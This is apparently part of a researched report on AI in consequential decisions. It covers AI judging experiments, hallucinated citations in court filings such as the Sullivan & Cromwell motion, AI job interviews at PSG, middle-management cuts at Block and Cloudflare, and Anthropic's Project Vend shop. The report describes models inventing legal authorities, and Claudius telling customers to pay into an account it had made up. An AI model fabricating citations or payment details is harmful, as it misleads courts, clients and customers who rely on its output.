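For people who value consistency, GPT-5 did what the law is supposed to do by giving the same answer whoever the parties were. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* includes fidelity in judicial fairness, meaning that judges apply the law even when they dislike the outcome. In a civil case, favouring one side out of sympathy also harms the other. If a judge stretches the law for a likeable passenger, the driver has to pay more.

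Consistent decisions also let people predict the result and settle without paying for a hearing. The Association already sells a Resolution Simulator that estimates the likely outcome from one party's documents. The simulator would be much less useful if awards depended on which arbitrator took the case.

Posner and Saran drew a more cautious conclusion from their first experiment. In passages that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they argue that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result is a strength, despite appearing to be a weakness. For example, a judge might refuse to fine an ambulance driver under a rule that bans all vehicles from a park. They also argue that because GPT-4o decided like law students, it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are also better judges than the professionals.

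The comparison with students is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that experience makes judges decide better. Experience might also make them more willing to trust their sympathies. The experiment had no measure of which decisions were better, apart from whether they followed precedent. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the results might show the judges' fallibility, their superior wisdom, or both.

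On balance, the experiments point more towards fallibility, at least in these cases. Following precedent is not unjust merely because a defendant seems pleasant. The car case is less clear, because a standard gives judges discretion that they may legitimately use. Posner and Saran acknowledge this in a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, although they count every departure from the law as an error.

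If discretion explained most of the departures, we would expect judges to have followed the law far more often when they had a rule. They followed it somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 30 judges in each group, the experiment could have missed even a gap of 20 percentage points, so discretion may explain part of the result. A better test of wisdom would include versions in which following the rule leads to an obviously absurd outcome. Departing from the law mainly in those versions would show good judgement.

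Posner also gives arguments for keeping human judges that don't depend on how accurately they apply the law. In the lecture, he noted that the reasons an AI model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision. But he also thinks judges' published reasons differ from their real ones, so this objection applies to people too. His stronger argument is about accountability. When a case could go either way, he wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

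### How far the experiments reach

Both experiments gave the decision-maker a fixed set of facts and a narrow legal question. Real judges often have to establish the facts themselves, from witnesses who contradict one another and documents that may be missing. The Association's tool does not deal with witnesses, but a construction dispute can still depend on which of two site reports to believe. GPT-5's perfect score does not show how well it would make that kind of judgement.

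Lawyers in a real case also try to influence the decision. Ho and Martin tested a newer model on questions from a federal appeal about TikTok. It gave impressive answers, but when one question misdescribed an earlier court ruling, it did not correct the mistake and based its answer on it. Ho and Martin also cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording altered how models interpreted ordinary words in legal texts. A model could therefore ignore the parties' personal appeal, as GPT-5 did, and still reach different results depending on how their lawyers phrased the issue.

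AI's legal ability extends beyond the two experimental cases. In a blinded study that Ho and Martin describe, contract law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers in about 75% of comparisons. They rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the best model scores almost 89%. It still gets about one answer in nine wrong, so a perfect record on one car accident case is not a reason to expect a perfect record across the law.

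Repeated runs of GPT-5 also show only how one model decides, whereas the 61 judges were separate decision-makers. A different model might decide differently, and OpenAI has since replaced both of the models that Posner and Saran used. If many courts relied on one model that misunderstood a doctrine, they could all make the same error, but an appeal court could correct it publicly. Arbitration is confidential and allows little appeal, so the same error could recur in the Association's awards for years before anyone outside noticed.

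Gorer also warns that if earlier arbitrators tended to favour certain contract clauses, an AI trained on their awards may favour the same clauses. Its drafts would then be consistent with past practice but not necessarily right.

Finally, Posner and Saran compared AI alone with judges alone, whereas the Association combines an AI draft with a human arbitrator. Much of the consistency could disappear if arbitrators revise the drafts according to their own sympathies. If they sign nearly everything, the consistency will survive, along with any errors in the drafts. The Association could test this by giving the same case files to several arbitrators, some with the AI's draft and some without. It could then compare how much their awards differed, as the insurance company in *Noise* did with its underwriters. Planting a few wrong drafts, as at the furniture shop, would show how often arbitrators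 catch errors.

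## Invented citations in urgent court filings

A document filed in court goes to opposing lawyers, who gain from finding mistakes in it, whereas neither side in an AI-led arbitration sees the draft award. In April 2026, opposing lawyers found errors that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, had missed. Some were AI hallucinations, which in legal work are usually invented court decisions or misquotations of real ones.

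### The Prince Global Holdings motion

Sullivan & Cromwell represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and linked to an alleged forced-labour scam business in Cambodia. The liquidators are trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to repay victims. Events moved quickly, as the firm's letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), and press reports describe:

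1. On 8 April, the liquidators asked a New York bankruptcy court to recognise the case already under way in the British Virgin Islands.
2. On 9 April, the firm filed an emergency motion asking the court for immediate help in protecting the assets, partly without prior notice to the other side.
3. Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found errors in the motion. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), it told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed earlier decisions and cited a case that did not exist.
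4. On the evening of 16 April, Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, learned of the errors. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank its lawyers and apologise.
5. On 18 April, a Saturday, Dietderich apologised to the judge, took responsibility and promised a corrected motion the same day.

The letter lists corrections to 42 paragraphs in six documents. Half are in the emergency motion, and the firm believed that AI had caused none of the errors in the other five documents. One correction to the motion keeps the cited case but changes the quotation. The motion had quoted a court as finding that defendants "obscured the disposition of estate assets", but the corrected version quotes only a "cause for concern" that a company might hide them. The firm also deleted a passage that had supported one of the motion's most urgent requests by misquoting the Bankruptcy Code as allowing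 relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side.

The firm had three internal checks that could have prevented this:

| Check | What the firm required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two modules before a lawyer could use AI tools | In place |
| AI policy | An independent check of everything the AI produced, including each citation | Not followed |
| General citation review | A review of legal citations, whether or not AI was involved | Missed the errors |

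More training would probably not have helped much, because the firm's course already told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The failure of the general review is more worrying, because it missed both the AI's inventions and ordinary slips, such as wrong page numbers, that it was meant to catch. The firm did not reveal how long the reviewers had, so the review could have been nominal or merely rushed. It also did not reveal which AI tool the lawyers used or how much time the tool saved them.

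The errors also harmed the clients. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) estimated that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks. The judge does not appear to have published a ruling on the errors.

### Why invented citations are hard to catch

A legal citation has a fixed form that gives the parties' names, the volume and page of the published decision, the court and the year. A language model can produce a perfectly formed citation to a decision that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lawyers cited an invented decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A real case with a similar name, *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical*, concerns an unrelated matter. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that when the judge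 attached the fake decision to his ruling as a warning, the two main American legal databases briefly imported its text, with links to the other fake cases it cited.

Checking a citation also takes far longer than producing one with AI. A lawyer who researches by hand normally reads a decision before citing it, so she has already done much of the checking. An AI tool supplies the citation before anyone at the firm has read the decision.

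Suppose a motion cites 40 decisions, and finding and reading each one by hand takes 20 minutes, or more than 13 hours in total. An AI drafts all 40 citations in five minutes, but a lawyer needs ten minutes to open each decision and confirm that it supports the point. The job then takes six hours and 45 minutes if she checks every citation, about half as long as before, or five minutes if she checks none. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. In this example it uses up only about half of them, but a lawyer with a motion due that afternoon may not have more than six hours for checking.

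Checking a sample of the citations is a poor compromise. If the AI gets 2% of citations wrong, a motion with 40 of them has a 55% chance of containing at least one error. If exactly one is wrong, a lawyer who checks five of the 40 has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. The furniture shop could rely on a sample because its AI repeated the same mistake, but invented citations may share no pattern that a sample would reveal.

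Several people usually handle a filing, and each may assume that another has checked it. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of errors. If two reviewers each relax because of the other and catch only 50%, together they miss 25%. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, accepted responsibility for the brief but said he had received it at the last minute.

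Lawyers can make the same assumption about software. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed her AI platform checked its citations against a legal database. It did not, and invented authorities appeared in eight filings. Some lawyers may hardly notice they are using AI. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) traced a senior English prosecutor's invented precedent to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

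Urgency probably makes all of this worse, but the evidence for that is weak. Sullivan & Cromwell did not blame its deadline, and time pressure did not make experts in the pathology experiment give in to wrong AI advice more often.

### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It contained 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The legal data company Vaquill analysed the October version and found 1,492 American cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. Those involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

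Most of the lawyers in an earlier sample came from small practices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, half were solo practices, another 40% had two to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000.

That does not establish that small firms are more careless. If they also produced 90% of AI-assisted filings, they would account for 90% of the cases even if every firm were equally careful. Small firms may have less help with checking, as Pfefferkorn suggests, but large firms have had the same trouble since the sample ended. Besides Sullivan & Cromwell, the international firm Pinsent Masons reported itself to the English solicitors' regulator in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors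 In Chancery Case* describes an apology from a Delaware firm.

Nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings, so the error rate can't be calculated. The 2,334 cases would be about one in 430 if there had been a million such filings, or one in 43 if there had been 100,000. The true rate would be higher, because Charlotin includes only filings that a court discussed. If an opponent spots a fake citation and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, the list may never include it.

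The count can therefore rise for several reasons. In these invented examples, it doubles from 200 to 400 in four different ways:

| What changes | AI-assisted filings | Share with an invented citation | Share of those that courts report | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 2% | 10% | 200 |
| More use of AI | 200,000 | 2% | 10% | 400 |
| More errors | 100,000 | 4% | 10% | 400 |
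| Better detection | 100,000 | 2% | 20% | 400 |
| Much more use, fewer errors, better detection | 400,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 400 |

In the bottom row, the count doubles even though the AI-assisted filings have become four times as reliable. When the list grew from 149 cases to 690 in the second half of 2025, eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubted that better detection was the reason, because nobody had found many more cases from earlier years. This is a fair argument against better searching of old decisions, but judges and opposing lawyers may also have started checking new filings more closely, which would not add any old cases.

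The number of reported cases varies by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases, while the legal database Lexis had marked 889 decisions as discussing suspect citations and Westlaw, another legal database, had marked 797.

The quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Lee (2026), a barrister, still considers the problem significant in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, having expected better technology to have largely solved it by now. Charlotin's explanation is plausible, but late additions could raise the most recent figures, and better models may be making mistakes that courts are less likely to notice. Hicks (2026), in *How to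 Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that other courts had set aside, or conceded points unnecessarily for their client.

Medical researchers have measured the problem more directly in scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describes an audit of 97.1 million references. The audit found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of those papers. Courts probably catch a larger share of fabricated citations, because an opponent has a reason to look, but confirming this would require a similar audit of randomly chosen court filings.

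### Sanctions

Courts have responded with anything from a warning to the loss of the case. The lawyers in *Mata* paid $5,000. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 included a professional sanction and 158 included a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, but these figures combine penalties with opponents' legal fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay those who had uncovered the false citations.

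The penalty can depend heavily on how lawyers respond once someone finds the error. A federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, adding that a prompt admission and apology might have brought a lighter penalty. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* describes a judge who imposed no formal sanction because the firm's remedies satisfied him.

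Some corrected filings have been no better than the originals. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Masnick, writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports on lawyers whose corrected brief contained more fake cases.

A typical penalty alone is probably too small to make checking worthwhile. At $300 an hour, checking the 40 citations in the earlier example costs $2,000. If an unchecked motion has a 55% chance of containing an error, and a court penalises one error in five, a $3,000 penalty costs the lawyer an average of $330 per unchecked motion. Professional discipline and embarrassment may deter lawyers more, especially at a firm whose clients pay for its reputation.

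Nobody appears to have shown that sanctions reduce invented citations. Cases multiplied after *Mata*, but so did the use of AI, and the recent fall in cases coincided with better models. Florida may offer a better test. In late May 2026, its Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had considered but declined to adopt a certification rule. Researchers could compare random samples of filings from before and after Florida's change, both in its courts and in similar state courts without such a rule.

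### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do the quickest part of the checking. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. Hicks explains that this can expose an invented case but not a real one that fails to support the point. Such a tool could have flagged the non-existent case in the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, but it would have missed the false quotation about hidden assets because the cited decision was real.

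Charlotin has built a more ambitious checker, PelAIkan, which also looks for misrepresented cases. In a Kansas lawsuit, it identified at least two hallucinations in a self-represented man's brief, although the court had not established whether the brief contained any. One example is too little to judge how many errors it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. Because it can evidently find errors that a court has not confirmed, wider use of checkers could raise the case count if courts use them, or lower it if lawyers run them before filing.

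There is also little evidence on whether lawyers with a checker file more accurate documents. Some might use the time it saves to read the cited decisions more carefully, while others might assume that a citation needs no further checking once it passes. A law firm could find out by planting invented cases and false quotations in practice motions and giving the checker to half of its reviewers. If those reviewers caught more of the invented cases than the others but fewer of the false quotations, the checker would be leading them to stop reading too soon.

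## Job interviews conducted by AI

An employer can have an AI system gather the information for a decision and leave the decision to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested this arrangement in hiring. An AI interviewed the applicants, and human recruiters decided who got a job. Unlike the AI arbitrator, the AI interviewer neither drafted nor recommended a decision.

The two economists ran the experiment from March to June 2025 with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for large American and European firms. About 70,000 people applied for customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. Workers in this industry leave so often that PSG recruits all the time, and its recruiters can offer a job to anyone who meets the standard. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the experiment, but the company had no role in the analysis.

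An eligible applicant went through four steps:

1. A random draw assigned about 60% of applicants to an AI interviewer and 20% to a human one, and let the other 20% choose.
2. The interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes and followed a guide with up to 14 topics. Human and AI interviewers used the same guide, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI disclosed at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision.
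3. The applicant took a test of English and reasoning.
4. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test scores, then decided whether to offer a job. Recruiters judged the interviews they had conducted themselves, while each AI interview went to a recruiter who had not taken part in it.

### More offers and more people starting work

Applicants who drew the AI interviewer were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), gives the counts behind this result, shown here per 10,000 applicants:

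| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 870 | 973 | +12% |
| Started the job | 563 | 662 | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 462 | 542 | +17% |

The gain in retention came from more people starting work. In both groups, 82% of those who started were still there a month later. In *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss a later draft in which AI-interviewed applicants were 18% more likely to be employed after four months. That matches the increase in starts, so the new workers apparently stayed about as long as the others.

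Recruiters do not appear to have been more lenient after AI interviews. A lower standard should have brought in people who were less likely to take up the job or do it well, but 68% of offers after AI interviews led to a start, compared with 65% after human ones, and the 2026 version reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired.

The evidence on productivity is weaker, because the extra workers made up only about 15% of those who started after an AI interview. If they had been 20% less productive than the rest, the average would have fallen by just 3%. Benzell also points out that a few disastrous hires, or a few excellent applicants the AI interview missed, might not show up in retention figures.

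PSG's recruiters expected worse results than the experiment found. Of 173 surveyed, only 15% predicted more offers after AI interviews and 13% predicted better retention, while 61% expected lower-quality interviews. They made these predictions after the experiment ended, and 133 of them had already evaluated AI interviews. Yet among recruiters who had handled enough applicants interviewed by AI and by humans, 69% made offers more often after AI interviews. Someone reviewing one applicant at a time could easily miss a difference of one offer per hundred applicants.

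When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI could call at any hour. The AI also phoned applicants who had not replied to the invitation and asked which interviewer they wanted, and this may have nudged some towards it. Those who chose a human scored slightly higher on both tests.

About 7% of AI interviews ended in a technical failure, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. The AI group received more offers even with these applicants included in the table. A crashed call could still lose a good applicant the job, which the average does not show.

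### Two interviewers and one applicant

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to "controlled variance". The AI's interviews vary less than interviews by many different recruiters, but the AI still responds to what each applicant says.

Suppose Grace worked for a year at a hotel reception desk, then spent six months caring for her father. One recruiter asks about the hotel, hears how she calmed angry guests, and scores her 3 out of 3. Another notices the six-month gap, spends most of the call on it, never asks about the hotel, and scores her 1. Grace is equally suitable in both interviews, but her score depends on which recruiter called.

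An AI interviewer would ask every applicant about past work, so Grace would always get to describe her job at the hotel. It could also ask about the gap in her work history, which a fixed questionnaire might leave unexplained. The recruiter who decides would then know about both, whichever day Grace applied.

Interview scores are more informative when they depend less on the interviewer's choice of questions. Suppose applicants' suitability varies with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points, and the choice of questions adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of another 10 points. Only half of the variance in scores then reflects differences in suitability. If the AI cuts the standard deviation of the added variation to 5 points, that share rises to 80%.

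The transcripts partly support this explanation. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But human recruiters also ended more interviews early, for example when they learned that an applicant lived too far away. Covering the remaining topics in such a call would take time and add little useful information.

The recruiters' decisions fit the explanation less well. After AI interviews, they gave less weight to their score for the interview and more to the English test. As Benzell notes, they should have relied on the interviews more if AI gave a cleaner signal. Among people who applied in person, a one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after a human interview and 4 points after an AI one. The gap narrowed once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for differences between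 recruiters, jobs and applicants, with increases of 10 and 7 points.

Part of the benefit may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the person who decides. A recruiter who has just spent 15 minutes with a likeable applicant may trust their own impression too much, while one who listens to a recording may pay more attention to the test. PSG could check this by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another decide from the recording. If offers and job starts rose by as much as they did with the AI, the separation would explain the gain.

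Fradkin suggests scheduling as another explanation, since applicants may do better when they can talk as soon as they feel ready. Online applicants gained more from AI interviews in percentage terms than people who came to an office, as we would expect if convenience mattered. PSG could separate the two effects by making some applicants wait as long for the AI as they would have waited for a recruiter.

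Recruiters still judge answers differently when the questions are standardised. Their offer rates differed widely, and those who made many offers after human interviews usually made many after AI interviews too. Some of that variation reflects different regions and jobs, but an applicant's chances may still depend on which recruiter listens to the recording.

### Earlier interviews, later decisions

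The AI interviewed applicants sooner, but they waited longer for a decision. These are the median times, in days, for people who applied online and eventually started work:

| Stage | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Interview to offer | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Offer to first day | 12 | 12 |
| Whole process | 19 | 22 |

On average, the wait from interview to offer was 11.5 days after an AI interview and 6.1 after a human one. Jabarian and Henkel measured calendar days, not hours of work, although eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* describes the difference as recruiters needing twice as long to review the interview notes. Fradkin thinks the delay is procedural, since recruiters can score their own interviews as soon as they end, while an AI interview has to wait until someone picks it up. If so, PSG could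 shorten the wait by setting aside time each day to score AI interviews.

The delay matters because applicants often approach several recruiting firms at once. Those who received an offer after an AI interview accepted it about as often as the others (92% against 94%), but that comparison would exclude anyone who found another job before PSG decided.

The financial saving is also uncertain. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview in a low-wage country costs about $2.48 with a human and $1.30 with a cheap AI service. The firm would save $1.18 per interview, so it would need about 8,500 interviews to recover a $10,000 set-up cost. With the most expensive AI service they considered, at $3.03 per interview, it would never recover that cost. The estimate leaves out the time a recruiter needs to review an interview they didn't conduct. If reviewing took half as long as interviewing, it would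 cost about $1.24 and cancel even the cheap service's saving. In the high-wage case, where a human interview costs $6.37, the AI would save money even with that review.

In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits structured jobs with many applicants. A firm with one vacancy cannot benefit from making 12% more offers, so it would gain only if AI interviews helped it choose a better person.

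### When managers overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test gave managers a hiring recommendation, whereas PSG's recruiters had none from the AI. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it, even though managers could overrule the recommendation.

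A manager might pass over a high-scoring applicant because of something important that the test missed, or because a lower-scoring applicant shares the manager's hobbies. Researchers cannot judge whether a single override was a good decision, because nobody knows how long the rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers who often overruled the test with managers who rarely did.

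Suppose workers whom the test recommends stay ten months on average, and two managers each hire ten people. One manager overrules the test once and the other four times. The average stay of each manager's hires then depends on whether the overrides were good:

| Average stay of workers hired against the test | Manager with one override | Manager with four overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, if managers know something useful | 10.2 months | 10.8 months |
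| 7 months, if managers are biased or mistaken | 9.7 months | 8.8 months |

A manager who overrules more often gets better results only if the overrides are good on average. The managers being compared must also have similar applicants, because a manager with few strong candidates may have to hire low scorers and will lose workers sooner for that reason.

Hoffman and colleagues found the pattern in the bottom row. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often hired workers who left sooner. In terms of the review formula, they were reversing too many correct recommendations. Some individual overrides may still have been wise, and a worker who leaves early may have been very productive. But the firms paid for a substantial period of training, so short stays were costly.

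Instead of banning overrides, a firm could ask managers to record a reason before each one. It could later compare how long the workers hired through overrides stayed. If overrides for a particular reason, such as relevant experience the test ignores, turned out well, the firm could keep allowing them or add that information to the test.

### Bias and a shared interviewer

AI interviews could reduce some kinds of bias and introduce others. In PSG's survey of applicants, 3.3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey, and few of them reported any discrimination. Applicants also cannot easily tell whether an interviewer treats others better. For example, if the AI's speech recognition misinterprets an applicant's regional accent, the applicant may not know that others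 had no trouble.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, warns that even a fluent conversation can reward a way of speaking unrelated to the job. PSG could test for this by having people with different accents give the AI the same answers, then comparing the transcripts and the recruiters' scores. It could also use the random assignment to compare how often men and women, or people from different regions, received offers after each kind of interview.

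A biased recruiter affects only the applicants they handle, but many employers may use the same AI. PSG's interviewer alone served 43 client accounts. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The outcome for applicants depends on whether the employers make the same mistakes:

| | Separate interviewers with unrelated errors | One system that repeats its errors |
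|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | 672 | 200 |
| People rejected by all five employers | Fewer than 1 | 200 |

Almost everyone gets an offer somewhere when the employers use separate interviewers, but the shared system leaves 200 qualified people with none, although the employers make no more errors in total. No employer could detect this from its own records, because each wrongly rejects 200 people in both cases. The AI's vendor could look for it by checking whether the same applicants keep failing at different firms.

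PSG's arrangement falls between the two columns. Different recruiters may review a person's separate applications, and each can listen to the recording and notice that the AI misheard an answer. But the recording won't contain the answer if the AI never asked the right question or the call failed. PSG could limit the damage by offering a human interview to people whose AI interview went badly, including those who had applied through the same system before.

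When many firms use the same AI interviewer, applicants also have more reason to learn how to game it, because a trick that worked at one firm would work at all of them. Fradkin compares this with the industry that coaches people for programming tests and consulting interviews. PSG's experiment lasted three months, which gave applicants little time to find such a trick.

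## Companies that replace middle managers with AI

PSG's AI took over one task, the interview, and recruiters still made the decision. Some companies want AI to do most of the work of middle managers, who supervise staff and report to someone more senior. That work has several parts, and AI has gone much further in some than in others. The furniture shop's refunds manager, for example, might supervise eight clerks:

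| Part of the job | What the refunds manager does | How far AI has taken it over |
|---|---|---|
| Passing information | Tells the director that complaints about one table have doubled | Furthest, mainly at technology firms |
| Assigning work | Gives made-to-order requests to the clerk who knows them best | In a few experimental shops |
| Approving | Signs refunds above £500 | In experiments, with people stepping in |
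| Judging performance | Decides whether a slow clerk needs training | An AI has recommended a dismissal, but people decided |
| Handling exceptions | Deals with a customer whose table collapsed on his foot | Mostly left to people |
| Objecting to bad orders | Refuses to reject valid requests to improve the month's figures | No company appears to have given AI this job |

*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that companies increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, to report on work and keep teams informed. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people, and that software can now do this coordination. If so, an AI that replaced all those meetings would save the work of about one manager in three. A company that removes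 more managers than that has to reassign their remaining work or leave it undone.

### Job cuts at Block and Cloudflare

Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, cut about 4,000 employees, or 40% of its staff, in February 2026, according to Payments Dive. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said the decision took about three weeks (Fortune, 2026). The fullest explanation came weeks after the cuts in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay by Dorsey and Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist who sits on Block's board.

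They argue that managers exist mainly to carry information up and down the company, and that AI can now do this instead. Block's employees work remotely, so their discussions, plans, code and decisions leave written records. An AI system would read these and keep a current picture of what each team is building and what is delaying it. Employees would consult it instead of waiting for a manager to brief them.

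Block plans to have three roles. Specialists build and run parts of the system. A "directly responsible individual" takes charge of a problem, such as merchants leaving Square, for perhaps 90 days and can draw staff from other teams. "Player-coaches" do technical work themselves and help colleagues develop. People would still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and cases where a mistake could threaten the company. The essay doesn't say who would set pay or dismiss people.

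One of its examples would give AI a substantial decision. The system detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage, puts together a short-term loan and offers it before the owner asks, without a product manager having decided to create that offer. Dorsey and Botha present this as an illustration and give no figures on loans made or repaid. They describe Block as being in the "early stages" of a change that will probably break some things.

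Block therefore cut the jobs before it had finished the system meant to coordinate the remaining staff. Layoffs alone don't establish that AI has taken over any decisions. Suppose a dismissed manager used to approve 50 expense claims a week. An AI system might now approve them, another manager might, or the company might pay them unchecked. The company saves the same salary in each case, but only the first is delegation to AI. No public figures appear to show which of these happened at Block, or whether its decisions have become faster or better.

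The same gap exists at Cloudflare, an internet security company that had cut roughly 20% of its workforce by June 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers", his term for people in middle management, finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He kept the engineers and salespeople, and said the company had a record number of vacancies in areas that drive growth. Goldman's account does not identify any decision that AI now makes in the measurers' place. The people who left included internal auditors, who are among those who would notice if AI made such decisions badly.

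Fast Company's *AI and the death (and rebirth) of middle management* also lists Amazon, Dell, Microsoft and Google among the companies that have cut layers of managers. Companies can do that without AI by giving each remaining manager more people to supervise.

### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In October 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, removing more than half of their middle-management posts. It expected AI to schedule work, write reports and monitor performance, letting each remaining manager supervise more people. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured whether this happened.

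The nearest figure comes from a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which about 41% said their companies had trimmed management layers. Fast Company cites this survey as support for the trend Gartner predicted, but Korn Ferry counted trimming of any size and for any reason. The 41% is also a share of employees rather than companies. If one company with 10,000 employees removes a layer and 90 companies with 100 employees each do not, 53% of employees will report a cut, though only about 1% of the companies made one.

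The forecast was probably much too high. In June 2026 Goldman described the flattening as "far from mainstream", and Williamson said the biggest changes were concentrated in companies with advanced digital systems. Even Block and Cloudflare are hard to count as examples, because their published percentages cover departures among all staff, not just middle managers.

### Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper and its AI boss

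In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, began a more direct test of AI as a manager. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

The shop lost money, through mistakes such as these:

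- A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold the cubes for less than it had paid.
- For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.
- It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

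Anthropic still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since better tools and models could fix many of these faults. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), partly supported this view. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for an item, and it could collect a customer's payment before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

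Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. It considered procedures among the most useful changes. For example, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them, which made its quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer but more realistic. A person was still involved in every purchase because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself.

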